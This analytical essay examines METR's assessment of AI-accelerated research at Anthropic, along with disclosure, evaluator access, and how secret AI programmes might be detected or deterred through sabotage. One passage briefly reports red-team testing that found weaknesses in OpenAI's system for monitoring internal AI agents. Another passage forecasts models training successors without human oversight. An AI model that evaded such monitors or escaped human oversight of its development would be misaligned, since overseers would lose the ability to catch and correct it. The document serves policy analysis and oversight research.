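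### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR at length and reports that Anthropic provided internal test scores, training compute figures, staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents and staff survey results. Anthropic also provided historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, which outside analysts must infer from public scores. METR interviewed about 15 employees.

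The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

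Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical one because it also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that some of METR's team disagreed with one another.

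METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If the effects simply add up, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress in a year without AI, instead of 2. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but wouldn't explain why it lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom makes important contributions by itself.

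### Models the public couldn't test

METR's data included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card, or accompanying technical document, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer models.

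The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, and 1.7 lies well within METR's confidence interval. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Thezvi says someone could argue this from the released models alone.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the latest models are so informative. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year. In one scenario, they jump 4 points once and then continue to improve by 15 points a year. In the other, their pace doubles to 30 points a year.

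| Time since the change | One-off jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 11.5 points | 15 points |
| 9 months | 15.3 points | 22.5 points |

After three months, nobody could tell the two scenarios apart. After nine months, the gap is about 7 points, larger than the uncertainty in a typical score. If the company withholds its models from the public for two or three months, an outside analyst will recognise the faster pace that much later than the staff can. In Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, says that frontier companies' internal models are sometimes weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows.

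Outside analysts didn't see a doubling in the public evidence. In spring 2026, Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend in the public index, although it jumped on Anthropic's own version, which probably uses more internal tests. The best public score across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year.

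These observations can all be correct. The public index follows the best model from any company, while METR compared one company's recent progress with its past progress. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4, according to Lorica. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with competitors, which would make its trend steeper without changing the frontier's. An outsider in October could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was gaining on its competitors, but not that AI was the main reason.

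### Ruling out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it had also done so before October 2025. Compute that grows at a steady rate contributes a steady amount of progress, so a faster pace requires either faster compute growth or a larger contribution from something else.

When total progress speeds up, the contribution from algorithms and data may have to grow by more than the headline figure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms and data contributed about 0.3 of a yearly rise of 0.55. If total progress doubled to 1.10 while compute still contributed 0.25, algorithms and data would have to contribute 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. Those figures describe the whole industry in an earlier period, so they only illustrate the arithmetic, but they suggest that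 a doubling of Anthropic's pace could hide a much larger increase in algorithmic progress.

An outside analyst would have had trouble reaching METR's conclusion about compute. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising quickly and it was signing very large contracts, so outsiders could easily have attributed any improvement in its models to more compute. To rule this out, they would have needed to know how much compute went into each model.

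Hardware still matters, though. METR's conclusion covers only training compute, and Anthropic might not have sped up without enough chips for its experiments and AI agents.

### How far to trust the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

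A commercial motive was also possible, since Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after METR published and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. However, METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for a reason to report it.

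Lorica reports that the estimate from the public part of the analysis ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the test scores. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If a company used to gain 12 points a year and now gains 23, its pace has risen by a factor of 1.9. Compared with a normal pace of 15, though, the increase is only a factor of 1.5.

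Anthropic's index also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI systems could be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. METR lists reasons it might have underestimated the speed-up, too. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. Outside analysts have far less information, which is a reason for caution when they make confident claims on the subject.

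### A threshold that moved closer

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Reaching it commits the company to extra precautions, such as protecting its models better against theft and monitoring more of its own development work. The company therefore had to judge several times in 2026 how close it was to the threshold.

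In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report covered models up to 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

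In a version of its share prospectus filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. It also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ*. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company treated the threshold as already reached in the 10 November version.

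| 2026 | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | Anthropic, prospectus | May soon reach the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About twice as fast |
| 10 November | Anthropic, prospectus | Threshold treated as reached |

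Much of what looks from outside like a dramatic change in twelve weeks may be a change in judgement. The policy applies when staff observe or expect a doubling, so Anthropic could reach the threshold without any new discovery. Playtech.ro describes the November decision as a reassessment of risk. METR and Anthropic also used much of the same data, so an analyst shouldn't count the assessments as five independent signs.

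The admission in the prospectus also means that a company's denial can be weak evidence even when it is honest. Suppose a company whose research speed hasn't doubled says so with probability 0.95, while one whose research speed has doubled says the same thing half the time because it hasn't noticed. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.9, so a denial would move an analyst who thought there was a 50% chance that the speed had not doubled to 66%.

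### Staff surveys

Anthropic's earlier assessments relied heavily on asking its employees. Its February 2026 risk report argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to about 18% of the staff could disagree (at 95% confidence), and they might be the ones who had found the best ways to use the model.

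METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation of research and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then. Six months later, METR found such a speedup. METR did accept that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model after release.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure that staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

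People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there's little reason to think people have become better at estimating. In a more recent survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of that effect too.

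Even an accurate figure for each person wouldn't give the speed-up for the company. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / f)

With f = 12 and s = 0.5, the overall speed-up is only 1.8. The half of the work that isn't sped up might be waiting for experiments, deciding what to try next or checking results. A 12-fold gain in individual productivity is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for the company as a whole.

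### Counting code and research led by AI

Anthropic also publishes figures that don't depend on employees' impressions. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer was producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

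These figures show heavy use of AI, but eightfold growth in code doesn't necessarily mean eightfold progress. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers will use AI to write tests, tools and experiments they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Claude might also use more lines than a person to do the same job.

The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what an observer wants to know. According to Sellitto, Claude led about 0% of the process of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3% in March and 26% in August. Sellitto thinks that, without intervention, models could train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

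Such forecasts depend on the choice of curve. A straight line through the March and August figures reaches 49% in January 2027 and 100% around December 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches 80% in January 2027. Both forecasts also assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first ones, but a company would naturally hand over the easiest tasks first.

Tests of research ability avoid some of these problems. In its August risk report, Anthropic gave several models' scores on a test of how well they could substitute for its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Readers of Anthropic's report could learn that the company had an unreleased model that did better on this test than Mythos 5, but they couldn't check the score by testing the model themselves.

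The table compares these measures with some that could be more informative but that companies don't regularly publish.

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much staff use AI | Ignores the value of the code | The company |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Whether staff find AI useful | People judge their own speed badly | The company, or an outside pollster |
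| Share of research led by AI | How much work people have handed over | Depends on the definition of "led" | The company, with an auditor checking a sample |
| Scores of unreleased models | How far ahead of the public the company is | Covers mostly checkable tasks | The company, or a reviewer with access to the models |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people still do | Job titles and tasks keep changing | The company, or a reviewer through interviews |
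| Spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | Whether AI is replacing human labour | Shared computers make costs hard to divide | The company, with an accountant checking |
| Share of AI-written work that people review | Whether human oversight keeps up | A quick glance can count as a review | The company, from its records |
| Yearly saving in training compute | Algorithmic progress itself | Varies with the size of the model | The company, with a reviewer repeating some tests |
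| Speed of teams with and without AI | The effect of AI on research | Slows down the teams that go without | The company, by assigning tasks at random |

The last measure would be the most convincing, because random assignment would remove the need to guess what would have happened without AI. But it would be expensive, and it would miss benefits that spread from one team to another.

The yearly saving in training compute is the most relevant measure for tracking algorithms. A company can measure it fairly directly by training models of the same size with old and new methods and comparing the results. METR has seen historical data of this kind at Anthropic, but the public has not.

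### Letting reviewers in

Anthropic is now arranging for evaluators to work inside the company for longer periods. Sellitto compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, and says Anthropic is working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's assessment was a separate project that Anthropic began earlier.

A permanent evaluator could notice a speed-up as it happened, giving more warning than a study that takes months. It could also check whether a company keeps commitments that outsiders cannot verify. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to build a more capable one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60–90 days. Anthropic also said it had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January.

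Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both dates. It also points out that the 14-day rule exempts safety research, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. An evaluator with access to the logs could check when a training run started, but would still have to judge whether an experiment was about safety or capability, and one experiment can easily serve both purposes.

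Evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation. A company that wanted to mislead them could keep a project out of the records they were allowed to see, or answer their questions narrowly. METR needed a lot of help from Anthropic's staff to interpret the data, including from the two researchers METR believes know the most about measuring the speed-up. An evaluator who depends on such help may find it hard to disagree with the people who provide it.

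METR has also worked inside other companies, but with different aims. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Such testing helps show whether OpenAI would catch a misbehaving agent, but not whether its research is getting faster. OpenAI's own public claim is much vaguer, that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

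### What the law can bring out

The November prospectus shows how a legal duty can make a company disclose information it might not otherwise volunteer. Securities law makes companies warn investors about serious risks, and false statements can lead to lawsuits. But the duty is to investors, so it brings out only what could affect the value of the shares, and it reveals little about companies that aren't selling shares to the public.

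SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, addresses internal models more directly. It requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so they are available to officials but not to outside analysts. Incident reports under the EU's AI Act likewise go to regulators.

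Amodei has proposed making several of Anthropic's voluntary measures compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks of models at the start of training and of models they keep for internal use, as well as those they release. This would fill a large gap, because a company can use a model for months to build its successor before any duty that begins at release applies.

### Whether disclosure helps competitors

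Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

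The argument for keeping details of methods secret is strong. If METR had published its analysis of bottlenecks, competitors could have seen which kinds of research still produced results and which Anthropic had found unproductive. People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly have a particular reason to accept some secrecy here.

But a government could see the details without publishing them. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for such information. Officials might leak it, and few could interpret it without expert help, but they wouldn't have to rely entirely on METR's summary.

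Companies also have less reason to keep their total savings in training compute secret than to keep their methods secret. If Anthropic published its yearly saving as a single number, competitors would learn roughly how fast it was improving, which might spur them on, but they wouldn't learn how it was done. Outside analysts would learn a great deal, because their best estimate for the industry still ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold a year.

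## What can be concluded when no sign is seen

A government that looks for a rival's secret AI programme and finds nothing has some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a programme if one existed, and better algorithms reduce that chance.

### What an empty search is worth

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country is running a secret frontier programme. When no programme exists, her search still raises a false alarm 10% of the time, so it finds nothing 90% of the time. A large programme with its own big data centre would escape the search only 20% of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability of such a programme falls to

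(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

A small programme that relies on better algorithms might escape 85% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 4.7%

| | Large programme | Small, algorithm-driven programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the search finds it | 80% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | 0.22 | 0.94 |
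| Probability after finding nothing | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 8 | 1.5 |
| Probability after an alarm | 30% | 7.3% |

For small programmes, the search provides almost no useful evidence, whether or not it finds a sign. About 93% of its alarms would be false. If it detected small programmes only 10% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate, neither result would change an analyst's estimate of whether one exists.

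Better algorithms also increase the number of developers that could be running a secret programme. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of running one. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If searches of all 20 find nothing, that chance falls to 21% if any secret programme would be large, but only to 62% if it would be small.

### When one cause silences several signs

An analyst might hope to make up for a weak search by running several. Suppose she still starts at 5% but doesn't know what kind of programme to expect, so she gives 2.5% each to a large one and a small one. She tries satellite images, aerial photographs, electricity records and building permits, and all four find nothing. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she can recognise and dismiss any false alarm.)

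Each search has a 52.5% chance of missing a secret programme, averaged over the two kinds of programme. If an analyst multiplies the chances for the four searches together, she gets a 7.6% chance that all of them would miss, and the probability that a secret programme exists falls to 0.4%.

Multiplying the four methods' miss rates gives much too low a chance that all of them miss a small programme, because they all look for the physical footprint of a big site. The searches are four separate chances to find a large programme, but a small one in an ordinary-looking building escapes all of them for the same reason. In the extreme case, the four together are no better than one and miss it 85% of the time.

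| | Before the searches | After all four find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Large programme | 2.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| Small programme | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| No programme | 95% | 97.8% |

The correct figure is about 2.2%, more than five times the naive one, and nearly all of it comes from the small programme. Repeating the same searches next year wouldn't help much, because the building would still look ordinary.

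*How to Catch a GPU* finds this pattern in real detection methods. As sites shrink, satellite images and electricity records become less useful at the same time, and adding another method helps much only if it is independent of the others. Human sources are the obvious choice, because an employee's decision to talk doesn't depend on cooling equipment. But they aren't fully independent of size, since a smaller site employs fewer people who could talk.

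### Nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for about fifty years. Their big advantage is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large facilities or releases detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast this with the last stage, assembling the weapon, which can be done in a small laboratory. Monitoring therefore concentrates on the material.

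Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that standard nuclear inspection agreements cover only the sites a country has declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under such agreements, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to notice. Iraq came close to making a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War led to the discovery of its programme. The clean inspection results at Iraq's declared sites had provided almost no evidence about whether it had undeclared ones.

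Governments responded by negotiating stronger agreements that let the IAEA investigate suspect locations. Baker knows of no major failure under these agreements, but they have rarely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while such an agreement was in force.

The IAEA is careful about what it concludes from finding nothing. At declared sites, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the theft of the most sensitive material. It has no comparably thorough way to find undeclared sites and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In 2021, 132 countries were under the stronger agreements, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of them. For countries with only the standard agreement, it draws no conclusion about undeclared facilities.

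If the worldwide network of some 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear tests detects nothing, there has probably been no sizeable explosion. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. AI development has no equivalent event that an observer could detect from another continent, so the absence of a sign is weaker evidence.

### Iraq in 2003

Intelligence agencies missed a real Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991 and later reported one that didn't exist. In October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November and by March 2003 had reported finding no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

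If discovering a weapons site would raise the probability that Iraq had a weapons programme, then failing to discover one must lower it, even if only slightly. Some officials had broken this rule by treating the lack of discoveries as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. In the first example, an alarm raises the probability from 5% to 30%, and finding nothing lowers it to 1.2%. The average of these two, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 5%. An analyst who would raise her estimate after either result isn't using the search as evidence.

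The absence of physics papers that Flyorov noticed was different, because physicists would probably have kept publishing if there had been no secret project. Silence can be a sign of secret work only when we would expect to see activity if there were no such work.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet government went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people but gave few outward signs of its purpose, because its laboratories and fermentation tanks resembled those that make vaccines and antibiotics, and satellites couldn't show what was growing in them.

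The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was the accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts then visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied that there was an offensive programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

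Silence from human sources can be weak evidence that no programme exists. If Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, had 20,000 employees for 15 years, that is 300,000 person-years. At a 1% chance per person per year of exposing the programme, there would have been about 3,000 exposures. There were far fewer, because many employees didn't know the full purpose of their work, and those who did lived in a police state that made leaving or talking dangerous. A government project in a closed country might keep secrets this way, though a company in California can't.

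### Which precedent fits algorithmic AI development

Training a very large model is like making nuclear material in that both require equipment that is scarce and hard to hide. Baker is fairly optimistic that AI agreements can be verified, but only for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and only if governments first prepare the technology and legal powers.

Research on better algorithms is more like biological weapons research. It uses ordinary equipment with many legitimate purposes, it can be done at a small site, and the best evidence of it comes from insiders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for in the past.

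A secret programme could start with research on a few chips and then move to training on a large cluster. But a leading AI company already has such a cluster, at a publicly known location. Using it for secret work would be like misusing a declared nuclear plant, except that inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing, while a secret experiment leaves the chips unchanged.

The amount an observer must look for also changes much faster with AI than with nuclear weapons. The IAEA assumes a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, and critics say its estimates of this kind are too high by a factor of 2 to 8. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 8 in less than two years.

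Baker thinks that few countries have kept a successful nuclear programme secret for long, because a secret bomb can't deter anyone or bring prestige. But a country with a more capable AI could benefit from using it secretly, and would have even more reason to hide the AI if rivals had threatened to destroy it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between countries pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one country tried to get it first and dominate the others, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual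 assured destruction.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the deterrence argument in three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. China therefore acts to sabotage the American project. The United States backs down because it doesn't want to risk a world war.

The second step works only if China learns about the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would, because data centres are visible and espionage is relatively easy. Better algorithms weaken the first reason, so the argument depends more on espionage.

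AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes this premise. It argues that governments would concentrate on compute, chips and data centres, and neglect new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though DeepSeek had published the training details of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, a month earlier. Governments can therefore hardly count on noticing an advance that a developer keeps secret.

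Unlike a nuclear launch, progress in AI can be missed or misjudged. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack, and that a rival might misjudge how dangerous a system is even if it were developed in the open. They also describe an alternative strategy in which the United States deliberately makes it hard for others to tell how far its AI has advanced.

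*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a circular problem in using threats of sabotage to secure inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such threats would give countries the leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on espionage alone. But a threat to attack when a rival crosses a line isn't credible if nobody can see the line being crossed, and seeing it may require the inspections. A country could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but MIRI notes that this would look like blackmail and be more likely to start a wider conflict.

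### The defence of the premise

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. Countries that can't see what their rivals are doing might attack out of fear. Talks, inspections and a known sequence of escalating responses would at least make that less likely.

They also say there would be enough time. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors, and they cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks has given "a fleet of thousands of AIs" doing this research as an example of a red line and said it would be "discernible".

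The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make rivals' projects easier to see, and timely sabotage depends on seeing them more than most alternatives do. The second reply depends on who is looking. Chan and colleagues' estimate suggests that such a fleet would use too little of a company's computing for outsiders to notice. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the speed-up at Anthropic, even with the company's internal records. If automated research took six months to produce superintelligence, a rival with equally good access that started looking on the first day would have about three and a half months left to act. A later start or worse access would use up much of that time.

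Espionage might reveal more than satellite images. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, so a well-resourced country could read their plans and results directly, which would reveal algorithms as easily as hardware. According to AI Frontiers, China would find this easier than the United States would, because Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though many Chinese companies release their models openly.

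Companies are under pressure to fix their security, and Anthropic has committed to doing so as AI speeds up its research. If companies follow through, rivals will lose the ability to observe automated research just as it becomes most important to them.

### Missed programmes and false alarms

AI Frontiers illustrates the two possible errors with scenarios. In the first, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and sabotages it. In the second, American agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

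A government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, unless it gets better evidence. How much evidence it should want before attacking depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of attacking when there is no dangerous programme, and M the cost of leaving a real one alone. In the simplest case, where an attack on a real programme always works and has no other costs, attacking is the better choice if the probability of a programme is greater than

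F / (F + M)

If missing a real programme is 9 times as bad as attacking an innocent one, this threshold is 10%. In the first example, an alarm about a large programme (30%) would justify an attack, but not an alarm about a small one (7.3%).

Suppose that the government regards a missed programme as 100 times as bad as a needless attack, which isn't far-fetched if it believes that it would lose its independence for ever. The threshold for attacking then falls to about 1%. Since the probability of a large programme was still 1.2% after an empty search, the government would attack whatever the search found. Its rival would gain nothing by complying, and threats of sabotage can deter a country only if it expects to be safe when it complies.

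Real attacks are less attractive than the formula suggests. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even an attack on a real programme could end in disaster. MIRI reports that sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them in the small sample of tabletop exercises its author had experienced.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival reaching AGI first. Resilience reduces M in the formula. If a missed programme were only 4 times as bad as a mistaken attack, the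 threshold would rise to 20%, and a government could tolerate far more uncertainty about what its rivals were doing. This approach doesn't require detecting a better algorithm, but it assumes that a country can survive being second.

### Agreeing in advance which signs count

AI Frontiers calls for countries to set clear thresholds for action. One reason to do so before a crisis is that people interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe, as some officials did with Iraq. Analysts can't so easily count every result as confirmation if they have written down beforehand what they would expect to find and how often they would find it by chance.

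An agreement can also make the signs more informative. Suppose a country with a secret programme has a 60% chance of having an undisclosed site with 10,000 AI chips, and a country without one has a 30% chance, since companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Finding such a site would raise the probability of a secret programme only from 5% to about 10%. If an agreement required countries to declare all such sites, perhaps only 2% of countries without a secret programme would still have an undisclosed one, through oversight. Finding one would then raise the probability from 5% to 61%. Nuclear agreements already work this way. Baker notes that countries generally have no peaceful reason for an undeclared nuclear facility.

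Countries would also have to agree on what happens when inspectors can't tell whether a country is complying. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council because it can't verify compliance, for instance when the country refuses access. It doesn't need proof of a weapons programme, though in practice it usually waits for stronger evidence.

The signs that are easiest to agree on may not be the most useful. MIRI recommends restricting AI development early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because rivals could monitor these activities. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. But better algorithms make these signs less relevant, so an agreement that relied on them would have to keep lowering its limits.

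Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Precise lines would also show a cheat what to hide and how far it could safely go.

That argument is strongest for military responses. Asking a mistaken question does very little harm, so a government could reasonably request an explanation or an inspection when it thinks there is only a 5% chance of a secret programme. It could publish the signs that would lead it to ask while keeping its rivals uncertain about when it would attack.
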